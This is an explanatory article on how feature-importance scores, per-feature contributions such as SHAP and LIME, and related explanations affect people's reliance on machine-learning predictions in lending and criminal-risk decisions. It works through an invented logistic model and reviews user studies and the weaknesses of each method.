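# Feature importance, feature contributions, similar cases and counterfactuals: which explanations help people judge machine-learning predictions?

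## What is compared, and what counts as helping?

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past cases how to predict the outcome of new ones. Lenders use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, and some courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another offence. Usually the model does not have the last word. A loan officer or a judge reads the case, sees the prediction and decides, and so needs some way of telling when to follow the prediction and when to overrule it. Designers of these systems hope that an explanation, displayed next to the prediction, will help. Four kinds are common:

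- Feature importance is a global score for how much the model's performance over a whole dataset depends on a feature, meaning one of the pieces of information the model takes in, such as age.
- Feature contribution is a signed score for how far a feature's value moved one particular prediction up or down from a stated baseline.
- A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the past cases most similar to the present one, usually with their true outcomes.
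- A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the case, as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different prediction.

### The decision setting

In experiments on explanations, participants take the role of a decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a judge. They read a case, see the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and give a final judgement, which the experimenters compare with the true outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to earlier research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides how to use it. Studies with a model as the advisor became more common around 2020, and they typically used models that output a single label.

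What such an experiment can show depends on the comparison group. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to estimate the risk that real defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, or that real borrowers would default. One group saw no model, another saw only the model's prediction as a number, and a further group saw the number with a list of the features that had pushed it notably up or down. The group that saw only the number is the natural control here, because comparing the explanation group with it isolates the effect of the explanation. A comparison with the group that saw no model would measure the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used a prediction-only control to test how all four types of explanation affect understanding,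 uncertainty awareness and trust calibration.

Experimenters also choose when to reveal the prediction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) distinguish a one-step workflow, in which participants see the prediction together with the case, from a two-step workflow, in which they answer alone, then see the prediction and may revise their answer. A one-step design is quick, and many real decision aids probably work that way. But when a participant's final answer matches the prediction, experimenters can't tell whether the participant took the advice or reached the same answer independently.

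Asking participants to answer before they see the prediction removes some of that ambiguity. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes that this two-step design can separate when the first answer and the advice conflict. If the first answer was right and the prediction wrong, the participant either keeps the right answer or adopts the error. If the first answer was wrong and the prediction right, the participant either accepts the correction or rejects it. When the two agree from the start, the experimenter learns nothing about reliance, because people hardly ever change their answer. In Spillner and colleagues' data, participants abandoned a first answer that the model had confirmed in only 0.68% of cases.

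However, asking people for a first answer changes the behaviour under study. The two-step group in Green and Chen's experiment made the best predictions in both settings, and Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who answered first agreed with the model less often. A two-step study may therefore understate how readily people follow a prediction that is on the screen from the beginning. The design has nevertheless become the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, of which 20 used two or more steps and 4 used one, with some using both.

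In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy at three stages. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation (a written rationale from a language model, or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image). Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after participants saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. The study is small, but it shows why the stages should be measured separately. If the researchers had compared only the first and last answers, they would have attributed the gain from the prediction to the explanation.

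No workflow guarantees that people read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of their explanations, and 87% of the participants who were shown it missed it. The model had agreed with the participant's first answer in all of those trials, so participants had little reason to read on. When an explanation makes no difference in an experiment, it may have contained nothing useful, or people may have skipped it.

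### An invented model and five past cases

The four explanations are easiest to compare when they all describe the same model. The example here is an invented model, with made-up numbers, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of Wang and Yin's tasks was of the same kind. The model uses three features: the number of prior offences, the defendant's age, and whether the current charge is a felony (1 for yes, 0 for no). A felony is the more serious class of crime in American law.

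The model is logistic, which means that it adds up its features on the scale of log-odds. If p is the probability of reoffending, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.39. The reason for the detour is that a sum of features can come out as any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds can take any value, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns them back into a probability. The invented model is:

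log-odds of reoffending = −0.7 + 0.25 × priors − 0.06 × (age − 35) + 0.3 × felony

A positive total means "will reoffend" and a negative total means "will not".

The case to explain is a defendant aged 25 with 2 priors and no felony charge. The priors add 0.5, being ten years younger than 35 adds 0.6, and the felony term adds nothing. The total is −0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.40, which gives a probability of 0.60, so the model predicts that this person will reoffend.

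One more prior adds 0.25 to any defendant's log-odds, but its effect on the probability varies. It would raise the 25-year-old's probability from 0.60 to 0.66, about six percentage points, and add only one point for someone whose log-odds were already 3. Anyone who reads a log-odds score as a change in probability will get the size wrong.

Five past cases, with known outcomes, complete the example:

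| Case | Age | Priors | Felony | Log-odds | Probability | Prediction | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.64 | reoffends | reoffended |
| B | 28 | 3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.62 | reoffends | did not |
| C | 33 | 7 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.81 | reoffends | reoffended |
| D | 41 | 0 | 0 | −1.06 | 0.26 | does not | did not |
| E | 50 | 4 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.43 | does not | did not |

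The model is wrong only on B, so its accuracy on these five cases is 80%.

### Predicting the model, and noticing when it is unsure

Some tests measure whether people understand the model. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for new cases, and their score is the share they predict correctly. The true outcome does not affect the score. In case B, the model predicted "will reoffend" but B did not, so a participant who answered "will not" would be marked wrong.

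Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran both kinds of test using photographs of plates of food. In one experiment, they told participants how much fat was on the plate and asked what a simulated AI would decide. In the other, participants judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation shown. The researchers call the first task, forward simulation, a proxy task and point out that it forces people to attend to the explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decisions.

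Uncertainty awareness is the ability to tell the model's confident predictions, with probabilities near 0 or 1, from its uncertain ones, with probabilities near 0.5. Case C (0.81) and the 25-year-old (0.60) get the same label, but a careful reader would trust the label less for the 25-year-old. A simple way to score uncertainty awareness is to subtract the rate at which people follow uncertain predictions from the rate at which they follow confident ones. People can see the difference in confidence directly if the interface shows the probability; otherwise, the explanation has to convey it.

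### Why accuracy alone misleads

The other measures concern the judgement about the case itself. The basic ones are simple shares:

- accuracy = correct final judgements ÷ all final judgements
- over-reliance = wrong predictions that the person followed ÷ all wrong predictions
- under-reliance = correct predictions that the person rejected ÷ all correct predictions

Suppose a model is right on 15 of 20 yes/no cases. Mara follows it on 12 of the 15 correct predictions and on 3 of the 5 errors. Jonas follows it on 14 of the 15 and on all 5 errors. Rejecting a wrong yes/no prediction gives the right answer, so Mara gets 12 + 2 = 14 cases right and Jonas gets 14 + 0 = 14.

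| | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 100% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 7% |
| Predictions followed, right or wrong | 75% | 95% |

Now suppose Mara is the average member of the control condition and Jonas is the average member of a group that saw explanations. The explanations would have eliminated whatever ability people had to catch the model's errors, while making them more willing to accept its correct predictions. Because these changes offset each other in overall accuracy, a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect.

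If a is the model's accuracy on a yes/no task, the person's accuracy is a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance). With a = 0.75, correct predictions are three times as common as errors, so a 13-point fall in under-reliance almost cancels a 40-point rise in over-reliance. As the model becomes more accurate, its remaining errors have less effect on the person's accuracy, even where catching those errors is the main reason for keeping a person involved.

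Schoeffer et al. make the same point about gains in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, where they show that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount while one makes people follow the model more and the other less. They also show that people who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones still score better if they follow the model more often. With the model that is right 75% of the time, someone who follows a random 60% of predictions can expect to be right 55% of the time, and someone who follows a random 90% can expect to be right 70% of the time.

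The same pattern can appear in real data. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 participants and a model that was right on six puzzles out of ten, the four groups that saw predictions scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference among them. Participants who saw a written rationale accepted 84.2% of the correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones, meaning that they rejected the prediction and chose the right answer. Participants who saw the model's probabilities instead accepted 75.8% of the correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. With 20 people per group, the difference in recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), so it is only suggestive. The researchers measured recovery rather than rejection alone because the puzzles had more than two possible answers, so a person could reject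 a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore does not show that explanations helped people spot errors. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues note earlier studies in which explanations made over-reliance worse.

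### One behaviour, several percentages

Researchers define over-reliance in more than one way, and the differences are large enough to matter. Suppose Mara took part in a two-step study. On the model's 5 errors, her first answer was also wrong twice and right three times. She kept two of those three right answers and gave up one. On the 15 correct predictions, her first answer agreed with the model ten times and conflicted five times, and she accepted the correction in two of those five. Her final answers are then those in the table.

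By the definition above, her over-reliance is 3 out of 5, or 60%. A researcher who counts only the cases where she started out right and the model was wrong gets 1 out of 3, or 33%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides that one lapse by all eight cases of initial disagreement, which gives 12.5%. Comparing over-reliance figures across studies therefore requires checking the denominator each study uses.

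Many recent two-step studies report two scores based on the cases where the person's first answer conflicts with the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the person accepts correct advice after giving a wrong first answer (2 of 5 for Mara), and relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps a correct first answer when the advice is wrong (2 of 3). The two scores can move in opposite directions, as they did for explanations with examples in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which is a good reason not to merge them.

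In some tasks, people give an estimate instead of a yes or no. Green and Chen's participants gave risks in steps of ten percentage points, so the researchers scored each answer as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², with the outcome coded 0 or 1. They measured the model's influence as the fraction of the distance from a person's first answer to the model's prediction that the person moved: (final − first) ÷ (model − first). Someone who starts at 30%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has moved two thirds of the way. For groups that gave no first answer, the researchers used the average estimate of people who saw no model.

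### Trust calibration and complementary performance

Trust calibration is the match between how often people follow a model and how often it is right. The crudest score subtracts the model's accuracy from the share of predictions a person follows. Jonas scores 95 − 75 = +20 points, which means he trusts the model too much. Mara gets a perfect score of zero, even though she followed three of the model's five errors.

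People can follow a model as often as it is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3%, if they reject only correct predictions, to 100%, if they reject only wrong ones. A stricter score compares how often a person follows correct predictions with how often they follow wrong ones. Mara follows 80% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones, so she has some ability to tell them apart. Jonas follows 93% of correct predictions and 100% of wrong ones, so he has none. This score is closer to what Raees and Papangelis mean by appropriate reliance, which is telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

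The most demanding measure is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together decide better than either does alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to explain why explanations so often fail to produce it. Mara's first answers were right in 13 of 20 cases (65%). With the model's help she reached 70%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Spillner and colleagues found much the same when they asked participants to predict student dropout. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the advice of a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases (about 73%).

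## What does global feature importance reveal?

A feature-importance chart usually has one bar per feature, with the longest at the top. Each bar's length shows how much worse the model predicts without the information in that feature. The most common way to remove that information is to shuffle the feature's values across the dataset.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

Permutation importance takes four steps:

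1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes and measure its average error.
2. Pick one feature and shuffle its values among the cases, leaving everything else in place. If the feature is age, each defendant gets somebody else's age.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

After the shuffle the same ages still occur equally often, but they no longer have anything to do with the outcomes. The model itself stays as it was, so nobody has to train it again and the method is cheap. In the form given by Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing such scores, the formula is:

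importance of feature j = average of L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − average of L(y, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is the case, y is the true outcome, and L is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss equal to the error rate. Because the result of one shuffle depends partly on chance, Burk and colleagues advise repeating the shuffle and averaging the results.

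The idea comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 paper *Random Forests*. A random forest returns the most common prediction from many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Breiman shuffled a feature's values among the cases left out of each tree's sample and reported the percentage rise in misclassification. In one example, the forest predicted whether members of Congress were Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

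Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this into model reliance, a measure that works for any kind of model. They give each case the feature's value from every other case in turn, n(n − 1) swaps for n cases, instead of relying on one random shuffle. They usually divide the error after swapping by the original error instead of subtracting, so a score of 1 means the error does not change and a score of 2 means it doubles.

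### The five past cases

Five cases give 5 × 4 = 20 swaps per feature, few enough to do by hand. Before any swaps, the invented model is wrong only on case B, so its error is 1/5 = 0.20.

Take A, a 23-year-old who did reoffend. With B's age of 28, A's log-odds fall from 0.57 to 0.27 and the prediction is still right. With C's age of 33 they fall to −0.03, so the model now predicts that A will not reoffend, which is wrong. The ages of D and E lower the log-odds further. That makes three errors in four swaps. Here are the errors for every case and feature:

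| Case | Errors with age swapped | Errors with priors swapped | Errors with felony swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| E | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Error over 20 swaps | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Importance (minus 0.20) | **0.30** | **0.10** | **0** |

The felony charge scores 0 even though the model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for a felony. In these five cases, adding or removing 0.3 never moves the total across zero, so no label changes and the error rate stays the same. In a larger set of cases, some totals would probably be close enough to zero for the charge to change the label.

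A finer loss also shows that the model uses the felony charge. If L is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, the same 20 swaps give importances of about 0.10 for age, 0.05 for priors and 0.02 for the felony charge. The order is the same, but priors now score half as much as age instead of a third. According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler stopped using misclassification as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the others. Anyone who sees a zero on an importance chart should therefore check which loss was used.

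### What a single bar leaves out

First, global feature importance doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. The 0.30 for age doesn't show that being younger raises the predicted risk. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, a feature's expected importance is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the coefficient's sign doesn't affect it.

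Global importance charts also don't show interactions between features. An appendix to *LUCID* (2026) analyzes a model with three independent features that outputs the first feature when the third is positive and the second feature otherwise. In any single case, either the first or the second feature has no effect. Yet averaging the paper's case-level scores over all cases gives each feature a score of 1. A chart with three equal bars would fit this model as well as one that adds up three equally weighted features. A permutation score combines a feature's own effect with its joint effects with other features, and a reader can't separate the two.

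For someone deciding a case, the most important point is that the chart is the same for every defendant. The 25-year-old with 2 priors gets the same bars of 0.30, 0.10 and 0 as everyone else. These bars are averages, so they don't show how much the rows of the table vary. Swapping ages never makes the model wrong about C, whose 7 priors outweigh any age in the data, but it always makes the model wrong about E.

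One could show a feature's importance for each case separately. Lecture slides published by CUSO, which runs courses for universities in western Switzerland, describe a way to do this for random forests by computing the rise in error for each case. This requires the case's true outcome, which the decision-maker does not have. *LUCID* avoids this requirement by measuring how far the prediction moves instead of how much worse it gets. Because that measure squares the movement, it does not show whether the prediction rose or fell. Feature contributions do show the direction.

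### When features move together

Shuffling treats each feature as if it varied independently of the others. Suppose the invented model also used age at first arrest. Shuffling current age would then produce defendants aged 23 whose first arrest came at 40. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, and Hooker and Mentch mention pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are extrapolations, and the importance score averages them in with the rest.

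Hooker and Mentch measured the distortion on simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five features had equal weights. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The linear models kept the correct order because they extend the same straight line into regions without data. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common.

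They also traced how this happens in a forest. They made the outcome depend on only one feature and added a second feature that was strongly correlated with it. Among the real data points, the forest's predictions depended mostly on the first feature. But they depended on both features where there was no data, with one feature high and the other low. Shuffling creates many of these combinations, so the irrelevant feature gets a substantial score.

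Conditional importance is the usual response. Instead of taking a value from any other case, it draws a replacement that is plausible given the case's other features, so a defendant first arrested at 40 could only get a current age of 40 or more. Burk and colleagues provide both versions, and their simulated example shows what changes. The outcome is twice the first feature plus the third, with some noise; the second feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the first but no effect of its own. These are the scores for random forests trained on such data:

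| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
| First (weight 2, correlated with the second) | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| Second (no effect, correlated with the first) | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Third (weight 1, independent) | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| Fourth (no effect, independent) | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

The false score of the second feature nearly disappears. But the first feature, which has the largest effect on the outcome, loses more than half of its score. When its value can mostly be predicted from the second feature, a plausible replacement can't differ much from the original, so the prediction hardly changes. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) show that in a linear model, a correlation of ρ between two features shrinks the conditional score of each by the factor 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 19% of its score,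 and a feature with a much smaller weight can rank higher.

Researchers disagree about whether extrapolation is worse than underestimating the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional scores or retraining, and they expect correlated features to score lower because each can partly stand in for the other. Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as serious as extrapolation, because they want to know how the features affect a particular model's predictions. The two sides are answering different questions. An analyst deciding whether to stop collecting a feature needs to know what it adds to the others, which a conditional score comes closer to measuring. But a conditional score near zero would mislead a judge who wants to know whether the model uses age, if the model does use it and another feature carries the same information.

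Conditional scores also take more work because they need a second model, which predicts the feature from all the others (*Disentangled Feature Importance*, 2025). Burk and colleagues list several ways to generate the replacement values. A fast one assumes normally distributed features and can't handle categories such as the type of charge, while a more flexible one takes more time and memory. Statistical guarantees also remain difficult, according to *Semi-knockoffs* (2026). Borgonovo and colleagues rescale the data so that no value can leave its observed range, then shuffle only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. They prove that the new cases are realistic if the features follow a particular statistical pattern, the Gaussian copula. For features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends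 one score for the whole group, which seems the least misleading option for a chart that non-specialists will read.

### Other global summaries

Another way to remove a feature is to delete it and retrain the model. The rise in error then shows how much the feature helped the training method. As Fisher and colleagues stress, it does not show how much the original model relied on the feature, because the comparison involves two different models. Shuffling and retraining can give very different results. In Breiman's diabetes data, shuffling ranked one variable second in importance, but adding it to a forest that used only the top variable lowered the error only slightly, from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two variables carried some of the same information.

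SAGE, short for Shapley Additive Global importance, divides the model's improvement over a guess made without any features among the features. It averages what each feature adds when it joins every combination of the others. With p features there are 2^p combinations, so programs usually sample them. Zhu and Apley propose a score that takes less computation. It moves each feature in small steps near real cases and adds up the changes in the prediction, which avoids both the impossible cases and the shrinkage. In their tests, it ranked features much as the older methods did when the model extrapolated well, and more reliably when the model extrapolated poorly.

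Many common charts average the size of each feature's contributions across all cases, ignoring whether they raise or lower the prediction. This measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) examined such a chart for a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third, but they were among the three most influential features for only 20% of the people in the data. Weekly working hours had a clearly lower average but were in the top three for 34%. A few people with very large capital gains had pulled up the average for that feature.

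### A check on the model

All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed in 2020 used global rankings somewhere in their work. They wanted a quick overview of what a model had learned, and they checked whether the top features were the ones they expected. One of them knew that the rankings are somewhat arbitrary, but valued them as a sign that the model was "relying on reasonable features". Global importance is most useful for this kind of check. If a model that predicts reoffending depended mainly on a case's file number, developers would see the problem immediately in the ranking, before anyone used the model.

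The check works better for finding a suspicious feature than for ruling one out. As the felony charge example showed, a feature the model uses can score zero. A model can also make the same predictions using a substitute, such as postcode for race. And a chart describes only one model, while another that predicts equally well may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Because they could not inspect how COMPAS works, they used criminal records from Broward County to fit models that imitate its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the good imitations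 relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

The chart is much less helpful to someone deciding a single case. The invented model predicts that both A and B will reoffend and is right only about A, but the same chart accompanies both predictions. It can't lower over-reliance on B without also raising under-reliance on A, unless the reader uses other information. It doesn't help with uncertainty awareness either, because a prediction at 0.51 comes with the same bars as one at 0.99. At most, it can make people more or less willing to follow the model in general.

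Global importance scores can help someone assess a prediction indirectly, by showing that the model doesn't use a relevant fact. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant has become seriously ill since the arrest may notice that health is not among the features and overrule the prediction for that reason. But a list of the model's inputs would help the judge just as much.

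## What do per-feature contributions reveal?

Feature contributions describe one prediction at a time, such as the one for the 25-year-old with 2 priors and no felony charge, relative to a baseline. A logistic model makes the calculation short because it already adds up its features.

### Contributions in a logistic model

The usual baseline is the average case. The five past defendants have an average age of 35 and an average of 3 priors, and three of the five face a felony charge, so the average value of that feature is 0.6. With these values, the model gives −0.7 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.23. Nobody has 0.6 of a felony charge, but 0.23 is also the average of the five defendants' log-odds, so it is a sensible place to start. Subtracting the average case's sum from the 25-year-old's cancels the constant −0.7 and leaves one term per feature:

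contribution = coefficient × (value − average value)

| Feature | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | −0.06 × (25 − 35) | +0.60 |
| 2 priors | 0.25 × (2 − 3) | −0.25 |
| No felony charge | 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) | −0.18 |

The three contributions add up to 0.17, which takes the log-odds from 0.23 to 0.40. Youth is the only one of the three facts that raised the score.

These numbers are in log-odds, so, as with the effect of one more prior, steps of the same size change the probability by different amounts depending on where they start. At probability p, a small step in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the step. That multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95.

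In probabilities, the size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. The average case has a probability of 55.7%. Changing the age to 25 adds 13.9 percentage points if it is the first step but 14.9 points if it comes after changing the priors and the charge, and neither order is more correct.

### Shapley values

Shapley values solve this problem by averaging over all the orders. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which has become one of the standard ways to compute contributions for models of any kind. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The contribution of feature i is then:

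φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features already known come before feature i. The second is what i adds once those features are known.

With two features there are only two orders. Suppose the invented model had an extra rule that adds 0.4 for anyone who is under 30 and has at least two priors. Take as the baseline a 35-year-old with no priors and no felony charge, and compare the 25-year-old with that person:

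| Known about the 25-year-old | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither age nor priors | −0.70 |
| Age only | −0.10 |
| Priors only | −0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Age adds 0.60 if it comes first and 1.00 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.80. Priors add 0.50 or 0.90, so their contribution is 0.70. The two contributions add up to 1.50, exactly the distance from −0.70 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

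The extra 0.4 belongs to neither feature alone, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each. Someone who sees only +0.80 and +0.70 can't tell that the model contains a joint rule. If they subtracted 0.70 to predict the output without the priors, they would get 0.10, but the model would actually output −0.10.

Most models need a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a way to leave features out. Programs usually replace the omitted features' values with values from a set of background cases and average the outputs. With the five past cases as background and the original invented model's probabilities as the output, the baseline is 55.0%. Age contributes +13.7 points, priors −4.9 and the charge −3.9, which gives the predicted 59.9%.

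Filling the gaps this way can create impossible people, just as shuffling does in permutation importance. The alternative, as in conditional importance, is to draw only values that fit the features already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The second version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model uses a defendant's current age but ignores age at first arrest. Knowing age at first arrest still narrows down current age, which changes the expected prediction, so age at first arrest gets a share of the credit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two papers showing that this share can be large.

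### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates thousands of altered versions of the case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Unlike Shapley values, they don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They can also change from one run to the next, because the altered versions are random. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and their method KernelSHAP uses those weights.

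### The baseline decides the story

The 25-year-old's two priors had a contribution of −0.25 in the first table because the average defendant has three. Against someone with no priors, the same two priors contribute +0.50. The model and the case are the same in every row below:

| Compared with | Baseline | Age | Priors | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average case | 0.23 | +0.60 | −0.25 | −0.18 | 0.40 |
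| Aged 35, no priors, no felony | −0.70 | +0.60 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Case D (41, no priors, no felony) | −1.06 | +0.96 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Case C (33, 7 priors, felony) | 1.47 | +0.48 | −1.25 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, illustrate the choice with Anne, an invented applicant who was refused a loan. Depending on what she wants to know, she could usefully compare herself with one similar applicant who succeeded, with all successful applicants, or with successful applicants of her own age and income.

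If a display shows "priors: −0.25" without naming the baseline, a judge could easily conclude that having a criminal record lowers the score, or that the model's input lists no priors for the defendant. "Two priors, against an average of three, lowered the score by 0.25" takes up more of the screen but prevents both mistakes. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish contribution scores, arguing that the scores have no meaning apart from the assumptions behind them.

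### Why the methods disagree

Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP showed the patient's body-mass index as lowering the prediction, while LIME showed the index as raising it. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the case, also showed body-mass index as raising the prediction, but it picked out blood pressure where LIME had picked out insulin. The fourth method, which uses the slope at the case itself, ranked a score for family history highest.

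Sarpong and Commey report a similar result from Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

LIME and SHAP can give a feature opposite signs even when the model is simple. In the invented model, another prior would raise the 25-year-old's probability by about six points. A version of LIME that looks only at close neighbours and treats priors as a number would therefore give them a positive score, while SHAP with the average baseline gives them −4.9 points. The signs differ because LIME's score describes the effect of increasing the number from 2, whereas SHAP's compares having 2 with having a typical number. Something similar may have happened with the diabetes patient, if their body-mass index was slightly below the average in the data.

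Even the sign of a LIME score depends on the settings. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), LIME sorts each feature's values in tabular data into bins and records only whether an altered value falls in the same bin as the original. The score for priors then compares "about two" with all other numbers, and it can be negative if most of those are higher.

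Explanation methods can disagree for further reasons when models are more complex. *XALIGN* (2026) compared KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, on German credit data. The methods showed similar patterns for the length of the loan and the amount borrowed, but sometimes disagreed on the direction or size of other features' contributions. The paper suggests that disagreement arises where features interact, where the model's output bends sharply or where there is little data, and it recommends that analysts examine those regions more closely before acting on a prediction.

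Two models can also reach the same predictions in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same explanation method, SHAP, to models that made matching predictions and found that their scores still differed. The paper attributes this to the type of model. Two explanations can therefore differ here without either being wrong.

### Choosing between explanations

Because nobody knows the correct contributions, Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that doesn't require them. AXE takes the few features with the largest scores in an explanation and estimates the model's prediction from those features alone, using the model's predictions for the most similar cases. The explanation passes if the estimate matches the model's actual prediction. Each explanation method's score is the share of cases in which its explanation passes.

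AXE avoids a weakness of LIME and SHAP by looking only at real cases. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. Someone who wants to hide discrimination can therefore build a model that uses race for realistic cases and a harmless feature for artificial ones, and the explanations will show only the harmless feature. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), reports that AXE detected this kind of deception every time.

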